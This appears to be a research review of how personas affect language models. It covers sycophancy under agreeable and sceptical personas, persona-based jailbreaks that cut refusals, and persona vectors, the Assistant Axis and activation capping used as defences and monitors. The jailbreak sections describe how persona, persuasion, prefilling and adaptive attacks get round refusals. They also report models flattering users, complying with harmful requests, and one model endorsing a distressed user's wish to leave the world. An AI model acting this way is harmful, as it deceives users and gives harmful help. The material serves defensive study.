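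The last row of the table gives a reason not to expect one ranking for every kind of sycophancy. When users said they liked the work under review, the default model's feedback was already more positive in about 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, and neither agreeable persona exceeded that rate.

Tests on more powerful models show that the default assistant is still often sycophantic, and a persona could add to this. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages and adapted the pressure to the model's replies. With an ordinary system prompt, sycophancy rates ranged from 26% of conversations (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27%.

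In those conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. Shah and colleagues looked only at first replies, so their scores could miss most of the sycophancy an agreeable character shows once a user starts to insist. Nobody knows whether longer conversations would widen or narrow the gap between characters, and Pulipaka and colleagues assigned no agreeable personas.

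### The sceptical persona as a remedy

The evidence that a few lines of prompt can make a model less sycophantic is stronger than the evidence that they can make it more so. With the sceptic persona, Nova Lite's sycophantic answers fell from 6 to 1. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found in *SyPS* that an instruction to judge independently tended to reduce sycophancy in nine open models. In the FIGS tests, a system prompt that put accuracy first lowered the sycophancy rate on all eight models, including from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

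A sceptical assistant might reject true claims along with false ones. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this, and a model that contradicted everybody would do very well on a test made only of false claims. Other evidence is reassuring. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that models steered towards doubting roles stayed accurate when the user was right. In some FIGS benchmark scenarios, the user produces new evidence and the model should change its answer. Every model did so under both the ordinary prompt and the accuracy prompt. Neither result comes from the sceptic persona itself, so a company that plans to use one should test it on true claims too.

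The accuracy prompt did make the models colder. Pulipaka and colleagues also counted conversations in which a model ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings, or overrode the user's choices. Under the accuracy prompt, these failures rose from 1% to 16% for GPT-6 Astra, from 2% to 13% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 6% to 42% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of the failures under that prompt were severe.

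Naveed and Fain had 200 participants each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Although the objective persona's prompt asked it to be respectful, participants rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard sycophant. They also trusted the objective persona less than the default. Its prompt changed both how often it disagreed and how it sounded, so the study doesn't show which change participants disliked.

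In the same ratings, neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. At least in short conversations, a company that makes its assistant more agreeable may reduce its accuracy without earning any extra goodwill from users.

Coldness also seems avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a prompt that keeps the rules about holding a position under pressure and adds proportionate warmth, which is close to the sceptical base persona that Zhang and colleagues proposed. On the four models tested, it cut sycophancy by about half or more, while coldness stayed at or below its ordinary level. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy fell from 27% to 8%, compared with 3% under the colder prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it will probably do less well elsewhere.

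Developers can also fine-tune a model on data from low-agreeableness personas. Cheung and Yang propose this mainly to protect against the loss of safety that warmth training can cause.

### What nobody has tested yet

None of these studies gives a current flagship model an agreeable character without changing anything else. Naveed and Fain used a small commercial model and told it outright to validate people. Pulipaka and colleagues used flagship models without such characters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most capable model tested for sycophancy with a separate persona for each Big Five trait, and it answered 20 questions under each persona.

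A better experiment would describe each trait in several ways, so that a single phrase could not determine the ranking, and would vary agreeableness and extraversion independently. It would include true claims as well as false ones and let the user push back for several turns.

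## How far can a persona weaken refusals of harmful requests?

A persona can remove almost all of a model's refusals without making its answers much more harmful. In the clearest example, a persona cut the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o-mini refused from 98.7% to 1.3%, while harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. Other personas have increased harmful answers far more in small open models, one of which answered nearly every request harmfully on some benchmarks. Recent Claude models resist fixed role-play prompts almost completely, but they give in more often to persuasion and to attackers who keep rewriting a request.

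### The 2023 attacks

In persona modulation, an attacker assigns a model a character that is likely to comply with harmful requests. Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, tested it on GPT-4, Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna-33B. (This is a different team from the Shah and colleagues who tested 275 characters.) The persona modulation tests covered 43 categories of harm that developers' policies prohibited, such as promoting disinformation. Each model gave 45 answers per category, or 1,935 in total, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

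| Model | Harmful answers without a persona | Harmful answers with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

These rates come from the paper's table. The text of the results section swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but it also describes Vicuna as the least vulnerable of the three models, which matches only the table.

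The true rates of harmful answers were probably higher than the judge's ratings suggest. The researchers labelled 300 answers by hand and found that 91% of those the judge had flagged were harmful, but that it had missed about a third of the harmful ones. If its error rates were the same on GPT-4's answers, GPT-4's true rate was close to 60%.

But the increase does not measure a fall in refusals, because some of the questions were innocent on their face. A default assistant can answer a question about the roles of men and women in society harmlessly, while a sexist character will not. The attacks worked especially well in such categories, with success rates across the three models averaging 96% for xenophobia and 81% for sexism. A model that insults women in character has failed, but it may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. When a person adjusted the attack, the researchers did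 get detailed help with making drugs and laundering money, but they present these as examples and give no success rate.

Developers have long since replaced these models, but researchers still use the attack set. In 2026, Lu and colleagues ran it on newer open models to test their method for keeping a model in its default character.

### Fewer refusals, about as much harm

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *The Alignment Floor*, tested general personas that weren't tied to any particular request. The researchers used an automated method to search for the persona under which a model refused least, then tested that persona on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and 1,200 from another benchmark, TrustLLM.

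Under the persona, GPT-4o-mini's refusals on AdvBench fell from about 513 to 7, but its harmful answers rose only from 25 to 26. So at least 93% of its answers with the persona were neither refusals nor harmful. The model often replied without supplying what the user had asked for. On TrustLLM, refusals fell from 84.8% to 3.4%, and harmful answers rose somewhat more than on AdvBench, from 22.5% to 28.8%.

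A refusal rate can also make a model look safer than it is. Without the persona, GPT-4o-mini refused 98.7% of the AdvBench requests and gave harmful answers to 4.8%. These add up to more than 100%, so some answers were counted as both refusals and harmful answers. Errors by the automated graders may explain part of the overlap, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also saw answers that began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful material. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In a small sample of successful attacks, about a fifth of the answers opened with refusing, defensive or educational language. A script that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" would count many of these as safe.

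Ranking personas by refusal rate can also misidentify the most harmful one, which is a more serious problem for a worst-case test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeated their search on GPT-4o-mini, this time keeping the personas that produced the most harmful answers. The persona they found led to harmful answers on 45.1% of the TrustLLM requests, compared with 28.8% for the persona chosen by refusals, even though the model refused more often under it (23.7% compared with 3.4%).

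That ranking can reverse when an attacker adds another technique, so a persona that looks fairly harmless with plain requests can still be more useful to an attacker. One existing attack rewrites each request to give it a persuasive justification. On AdvBench, it succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 48.1% of the time alone and 68.1% of the time with the low-refusal persona. On TrustLLM, its success rate was 44.1% alone, 53.3% with the low-refusal persona, and 43.7% with the persona chosen for harm.

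The jump to 68.1% may overstate the harm. The judge also scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.13. On GPT-4o, the average fell from 3.30 to 3.14, even though more answers were judged unsafe and the success rate rose from 54.6% to 71.2%. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which graded its own answers in the main experiment.

The personas also worked on models that had played no part in the search. The table gives the results on AdvBench.

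| Searched on | Tested on | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, persona | Persuasion attack alone | Persuasion attack with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 99.2% | 1.5% | 54.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 24.6% | 59.8% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% | 62.7% | 48.9% | 63.6% |

Testing a persona only with plain requests can miss the danger. Under the borrowed persona, Llama still refused 87.5% of plain requests and gave harmful answers to 5.6%. But the same persona made the persuasion attack 31 points more successful, a larger increase than for any other model in the table.

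### When a persona is enough by itself

*Disentangling Intent from Role* searches for personas that weaken refusals and, as a defence, trains a model to ignore personas when deciding whether to answer. The search rewards personas that elicit harmful answers, and also credits a persona when its later variants do well. On AdvBench, the strongest personas raised the attack success rate from 0% to 95.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.8% to 43.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, with no persuasion attack added.

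This is hard to reconcile with the 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini. *Disentangling Intent from Role* also reports a rerun of the older search method, which reached 81.9% on the same Qwen model, so the better search is not the main reason for the gap. The targets were smaller, a different model judged the answers, and the score that guided the search may have differed too. Nobody has used the same judge to grade the answers produced under both sets of personas, which would show how much of the gap comes from the grading.

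Even when a persona gets a model to answer a harmful request, the answer may be too poor to use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability Claude models lose under 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The jailbreaks were of various kinds, not specifically personas, but a developer of a strong model still should not assume that a distracting persona will make a harmful answer useless.

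### Recent commercial models

The same personas can affect commercial models very differently. *PersonaHate* (2026) used 100 personas to generate hate speech for research on detecting it. Adding the personas lowered the refusal rate from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. A keyword script counted the refusals, so these figures have the problems described above. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards.

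Franco tested models closer to current ones, putting 7,826 harmful requests to three Anthropic models and counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed templates disguised the requests in several ways, including as role-play. A persuasion attack made one attempt per request, drawing on role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. An adaptive attack used another model to rewrite a request repeatedly based on the target's replies.

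| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed role-play prompts, which once worked widely, now fail almost every time on the two models tested with them. The results for persuasion are less clear. Under persuasion, Fable 5.1 complied with harmful requests 18 times as often as its predecessor, so a developer cannot assume that a good result for one version will hold for the next. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have inflated the difference.

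Refusals also complicate this comparison, because Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the persuasion and adaptive attempts, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among the attempts that the models did answer, adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%), so Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came mostly from declining to reply. Persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.1%), so empty responses don't fully explain Fable 5's resistance to persuasion.

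Differences between developers are larger. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results give a reason to expect searched personas to work better on some current models than on others. They don't show how much better because the leaderboard, like Franco's tests, does not separate personas from other jailbreak techniques.

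### Why a role weakens refusal

A persona may weaken refusals by making the harmful words in a request less influential. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimated which words most influenced Llama 3.1 8B's response to one harmful request. Without a persona, the words that named the harm had the most influence and the model refused, but with a persona, words describing the character's style had the most influence and the model complied. This explanation is appealing, but it is based on a single request.

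Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found that models still represent the harm under role-play but make less use of that information. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how differently a model represented the two. They compared the size of this difference with and without role-play, both at the request itself and at the point where the answer begins.

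On average across three open models on AdvBench, when role-play had overturned a refusal, the difference kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request but only 9% to 14% at the start of the answer. When the models still refused under role-play, 26% to 30% remained at the start of the answer. These results are evidence against the idea that a model simply overlooks the harmful words.

Editing the activations where the answer begins could restore refusals, so changes in those activations help cause the failure. But the edits were imprecise. One meant to undo the effect of a fictional scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma.

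Chowdhury and colleagues also question how much the persona contributes. They split role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and a set of task instructions and rules. Across four open models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. The persona had less room to make a difference because the other parts had already overturned many refusals. Still, attributing a role-play prompt's whole effect to the persona will often be wrong.

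Zhong and Li (2026) attribute a larger role to the persona in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They used activation steering, without any scenario, to make two small open models more compliant. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction late in the model's processing brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Strengthening the refusal signal early in processing failed to restore refusals, but strengthening it late partly restored them. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the persona prevents this from producing a refusal.

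Steering turned only some of those lost refusals into harmful answers. By Zhong and Li's count, 42% of Llama's responses complied with the harmful request and 56% were incoherent or leaked only part of the answer. The 42% also depends on which automated judge is used. One classified 41.9% of the responses as unsafe, while another gave them an average harm score of just 7%.

In both accounts, the model recognises the harm before it fails to refuse, and this is the best-supported claim so far. The accounts differ in how much of the failure they attribute to the persona, partly because steering can affect a model much more strongly than a written description does.

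A persona may also keep weakening a refusal after the answer has started. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a model prompted to refuse could still return to the harmful answer under the persona's influence. When only refusal was strengthened, 38.0% of role-play attacks still succeeded, compared with 79.5% when only the persona was suppressed and 17.5% when both were done. The need for both corrections appeared in models that do not use the transformer, the design behind most assistants, so it may not apply to those assistants.

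*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that leading models played villains noticeably worse than good characters, and had the most trouble with deceitful, manipulative and selfish roles. At least some of the default assistant's training therefore survives the change of role. If the new character completely replaced the old one, values included, a safety-trained model should play a villain as convincingly as a hero.

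### Defences in the prompt

The simplest defence is another instruction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried telling the model not to adopt bad personas, putting safety first in the prompt, and having another model reword the persona. The best result on AdvBench came from warning GPT-4o about bad personas, which raised its refusals from 0.8% to 48.5%. The same warning raised GPT-4o-mini's refusals only from 1.3% to 5.0%. No defence restored even half of either model's original refusals. The researchers did not report whether harmful answers became less common, which developers would most want to know.

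Developers can also use a persona for protection. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate for attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a larger gain from roles such as a mother or a judge, which cut DeepSeek-V3's unsafe outputs on a jailbreak benchmark from 81.4% to 3.6%. But this method also uses role-playing critics to review and revise each answer, which adds work to every reply, and the reported drop does not separate the roles' effect from the critics' effect.

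### Training a model to hold its ground

A company that can change a model's weights has stronger options. *Disentangling Intent from Role* tested its persona-invariant training against personas from a different source than the training personas. Average attack success fell from 60.1% to 5.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of the gain came from ordinary training on safe answers and preferences. Without the part that ties answers under a persona to those without one, the rates would have been 9.9% and 7.2%. The full method also made the models refuse more harmless requests, 9.1% instead of 5.4% on Qwen and 17.9% instead of 12.8% on Llama. Role-playing scores hardly changed, which suggests that companies that sell characters can make a model refuse more consistently without narrowing its range of roles.

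*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026) instead makes the safe role part of the model. It trains the model mostly on an honest, kind and principled fictional character's answers to personality and values questionnaires, and to everyday situations based on them. Only a small share of the training data are refusals of jailbreaks. The idea is that a model that has learned the character's values will apply them to attacks that were not in its training data.

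The baseline below is ordinary fine-tuning on a similar amount of text, including refusals of the same jailbreaks. Attack success is averaged over five benchmarks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the answer so that the model begins by agreeing. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered in full.

| Model | Attack success before training | After: ordinary / safe role | Under prefilling: ordinary / safe role | Harmless requests answered: ordinary / safe role |
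|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.6% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 65.1% / 23.3% | 24.4% / 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 15.3% / 8.7% | 42.6% / 16.5% | 30.0% / 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.6% | 14.1% / 14.4% | 41.3% / 19.6% | 24.0% / 35.6% |
| LRC-4B | 37.2% | 22.2% / 18.8% | 12.7% / 5.0% | 49.6% / 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% / 21.9% | 17.2% / 28.6% | 26.4% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% / 3.5% | 6.7% / 1.9% | 56.8% / 66.4% |

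The method works best against prefilling, where an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer, so prefilling removes much of the protection. The safe role gave much better protection on all four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

Training takes less than five minutes on a single graphics processor for LRC-4B, and it lowered average scores on nine tests of general ability by at most 0.2 points. Putting the same role in LRC-4B's system prompt cut attack success only from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training cut it to 18.8%.

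However, helpfulness drops sharply. After safe-role training, Llama fully answered only 54.0% of the harmless requests, which is more than the 30.0% after ordinary training but still unacceptable for a product. Removing the everyday situations from the training data made most of the models safer against standard attacks but even less helpful.

Safe-role training also had its weakest results on the models most like a finished assistant. The two Instruct models had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and on both, ordinary fine-tuning led to lower average attack success than safe-role training did. On Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, safe-role training raised the success rate of prefilling attacks above its original 22.5%. On Qwen3 4B Instruct, 7.18% of the role-play jailbreaks in one benchmark succeeded both before and after safe-role training, while ordinary fine-tuning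 cut this to 1.28%. A developer with a finished assistant has more reason to try persona-invariant training, which achieved its results on two models that had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

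## How persona directions inside a model are found, steered and limited

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a character trait. Researchers can use it to detect, strengthen or weaken the trait. A related direction, the Assistant Axis, runs from the other roles a model can play to its default assistant. In two open models, keeping activations near the default end cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. These directions can help a tester choose personas and notice drift, but a character's position along them only roughly predicts its behaviour.

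### From contrasting prompts to a persona vector

Lambert sets out the usual method, which for sycophancy goes as follows:

1. A strong language model reads a short description of the trait and writes pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair encourages flattery and the other discourages it.
2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researcher picks a layer, one of the several dozen stages through which the model processes text, and averages the activations there over each answer.
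4. The researcher averages the results for each group of answers and subtracts one average from the other.

v = average activation of sycophantic answers − average activation of non-sycophantic answers

Subtraction removes most of what the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps whatever differs. If the flattering answers are also longer or more excited, the vector will partly reflect length or excitement too.

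To detect the trait, the researcher measures how far a new activation h extends in the direction of v. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of v, where the number α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the trait:

projection = (h · v) / length of v

steered activation = h + α × v

This example uses activations of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. If activations average (3, 1) for the sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for the others, then v is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5. Steering with α = 0.5 adds (1, 0), which raises the projection to 3.5 and leaves the second number unchanged.

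The effect usually grows with α. In Lambert's account, increasing α when steering towards sycophancy takes a model from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. But some research suggests that the effect eventually shrinks if α keeps rising.

Researchers can also combine vectors. Lambert describes work by Feng and colleagues, who extracted one vector for each end of each Big Five trait, including a "compassionate" and a "self-interested" vector for agreeableness. Vectors for different traits pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and for nine of the ten, the measured personality score rose almost linearly with α. A tester could therefore try to raise agreeableness while holding extraversion constant, which is hard to do with a written character. However, a model's personality scores can change without much change in how often it gives way to users.

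### Which traits steering brings out

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), the most extensive survey of persona vectors, suggests that steering works best on behaviour that a model rarely shows by default. It tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed a trait, from 0 to 100. Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained little from it, while steerable traits started lower and gained at least 10 points. Intractable traits either barely responded to steering or produced no usable examples for building a vector.

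Sycophancy was steerable in both models. In gpt-oss-20b, sycophancy and excessive validation were among the five traits that steering increased most. By contrast, patience and all nine traits related to working as an agent were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked ten of the 17 traits about talking to patients as undesirable, and neither model showed any of those ten by default. A tester who observed only the default assistant would therefore have seen little of the behaviour that steering could bring out.

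A model may have a trait even if prompting doesn't bring it out. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to play an evil character, it refused, so they had no examples to build a vector from. They instead steered it with a vector from a less safe version of the same model, and its average score for evil reached 62. It still refused in some cases because it detected in its written reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course.

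Steering a model toward two traits at once does not reliably produce both. Of 171 pairs tested in Qwen3-8B, only 64 produced both traits at close to full strength. In 40 pairs, both traits weakened sharply, even though each trait was steerable on its own. If a tester steers a model to be both sycophantic and reckless and sees neither, the vectors may have interfered with each other.

Computing time also limits how many traits a tester can cover. A full search over layers and strengths took Zeng and colleagues about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor. They propose a faster first check, which scores the unsteered model on 20 to 40 prompts and skips the search for traits the model already shows strongly. The check matched the full search on 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in the other. But gpt-oss-20b judged the answers, including its own. The study also did not compare the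 trait vectors with random ones, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model rather than from the trait.

### Watching for a trait

The projection onto the persona direction at the end of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait, so a developer could flag a conversation before the model answers.

A monitor also has to work on kinds of conversation it wasn't built for. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built a sycophancy direction from five sycophantic characters, such as a yes-man and an enabler, and five others, such as a critic and a blunt adviser. Without further training, the direction had some success identifying sycophantic answers in five datasets that weren't used to build it.

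Mahadik and Skapars also trained ordinary detectors on the datasets themselves. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and a detector trained on one group worked well within it but poorly on the other. Limiting the detectors to a few directions drawn from the characters improved their performance across the groups. Models may therefore represent sycophancy internally in more than one way, and a monitor that detects one kind can miss another. They tested only two small Llama models.

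In Mahadik and Skapars's results, the default assistant lies close to the harmless characters, such as the critic. This fits poorly with the tests in which a Llama model's default agreed with users far more often than most of 275 characters did. The two studies used different Llama models and characters, and Mahadik and Skapars chose some of theirs for being extreme flatterers. Still, a position near the critics does not prove that a default assistant corrects its users.

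Developers can apply the same measurement to training data. Lambert describes a check that flags examples likely to push a model towards a trait, and a method that adds the vector during fine-tuning so that the model has less need to learn the trait itself. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) projected two kinds of training data about the same seven false facts, "instructed-false" and "immersive-false", onto eight trait directions. Only sycophancy separated the two kinds on every fact. The researchers also found sycophancy the hardest trait to interpret as a sign of misalignment, so a consistent signal can still leave a developer unsure what is wrong.

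### Borrowing vectors made for other purposes

A vector for reducing sycophancy can be made without examples of sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* applied role vectors published by Lu and colleagues to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Each role vector is the difference between the model playing a role and the model acting as its default assistant. The study compared them with a purpose-built vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

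The test had 300 philosophical questions in which a user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. The main measure was a logit, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model was to pick the matching answer than the other. On average, the three sceptical and critical roles reduced this logit 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen.

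Those percentages do not show how often the models changed their answers. The table gives both measures.

| Vector | Gemma: change in logit | Gemma: change in sycophantic answers | Qwen: change in logit | Qwen: change in sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
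| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

Counting sycophantic answers reverses the comparison between models. On Gemma, the three roles reduced these answers by an average of 9.2 points, slightly more than the purpose-built vector did. On Qwen, they reduced them by 13.0 points, or 62% of the vector's effect. The judge explains much of the gap. If a question starts with a logit of 3.0, the model is about 20 times more likely to pick the user's answer. Cutting the logit by 1.7 lowers that to nearly four times, but the model still picks the user's answer.

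Gemma's result is also a weak guide to what the steered model would say in conversation. Its sycophancy rate started at 59.7%, so a fall of 9 or 10 points brings it to about 50%. A model that ignored the user would score about 50%, but so would one that always chose the first option, because the test showed each question in both orders. Unsteered Gemma chose the first option 93% of the time.

On Qwen, some of the effect may not come from the roles. Random vectors of the same strength also lowered the logit, and their effects varied so much that those of the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The purpose-built vector has the same problem. On Gemma, random vectors did little and the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average, which is much better evidence that the direction matters.

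A role's name can also be a poor guide to what steering towards it does. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen, steering away from them did. The study left these two roles out of its averages, partly for that reason. The tuning procedure ended up steering Qwen away from the peacekeeper and the collaborator, so these two roles provide little evidence about how agreeable roles affect that model. Steering towards a pacifist at the highest strength made Qwen repeat itself endlessly.

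Borrowed vectors save the work of collecting examples of sycophancy, but the researchers still needed such examples to choose the steering strength. They checked factual accuracy on only 16 claims and did not test general ability, so a developer would need to test both before using the method in a product.

### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied how a model's possible characters relate to one another. They tested 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they generated 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge model removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest to get the role's vector. If a role had enough answers of each kind, they computed one vector for full role-play and another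 for answers in which the model still identified itself as an AI.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first direction was much the same in all three models. It ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to roles such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The default assistant lay almost at the evaluator end. On a scale where the most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from that end, whereas on each of the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end.

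Because the first component might not have this meaning in every model, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the vectors for full role-play

The axis points towards the default assistant, so a lower projection means a character less like it. Steering away from the default made the models more likely to take on a role completely. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but under steering it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role.

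The axis seems to exist before a model becomes an assistant. Lu and colleagues took it from two finished models and used it to steer their base versions, which had only been pre-trained. When these base models completed sentences about themselves, steering towards the assistant end made them describe more helpful occupations and more agreeable traits, such as friendliness and kindness. So some of the default assistant's agreeableness may come from the human characters it draws on, as well as from training that rewards pleasing answers.

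To test how the axis relates to harm, they sampled 1,100 cases from the 2023 persona attack set. The three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the attack personas, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time with the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant end substantially reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, because the models mostly redirected the user to something harmless. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

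### Drift without an attack

To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. Coding conversations and most writing conversations stayed near the default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved well away from it.

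Some of the resulting answers were dangerous. Qwen promised a lonely user its company forever and did not encourage them to see other people. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, missing a clear emergency. The users were simulated, and Lu and colleagues selected these conversations to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often real people receive such answers.

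The measurements suggest that the model responds mostly to the latest message, although Lambert describes drift as building up turn by turn. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

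The model can also return to its usual character after an attack early in a conversation. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker of inside information and answered several unethical questions. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to its usual range, and it then refused a question about fake passports in half of the repeated trials. A monitor therefore needs to check every turn.

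Much longer coding sessions may be less stable than these short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) put test questions to 23 models at 12 points in real coding sessions, one of which ran to 1,242 turns. A judge scored how much the answers still sounded like an assistant's, on a scale from 0 to 3. Average drift away from the assistant's manner ranged from +0.83 points to −0.15, so at least one model sounded slightly more like an assistant than before. These results do not directly conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured activations rather than manner, but they give developers of coding agents a reason to test long sessions.

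### How distance relates to harm

Lu and colleagues measured how well a model's distance from its default persona predicts harm. They gave a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request, using 2,750 openings and 440 harmful requests in total. The further the first answer was from the default, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

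Squaring those figures shows that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved towards, as with the angel and the demon. The relationship is more reliable at the other end of the axis, where harmful answers were very rare.

### Limiting movement with activation capping

Steering adds the same push to every answer, including answers that need no correction. Activation capping intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold, τ. With v as the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, the rule is:

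new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the projection h · v is 1.2 and the threshold is 2.0. The difference is −0.8, so the rule subtracts −0.8 × v. This adds 0.8 × v and raises the projection to 2.0. If the projection were 2.5, the difference would be +0.5, the minimum would be zero, and the activation would not change.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama but not on Gemma. After trying several thresholds and groups of layers, they found they had to cap several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. The best threshold was close to the projection of an average default answer, so the method probably adjusts some ordinary answers too.

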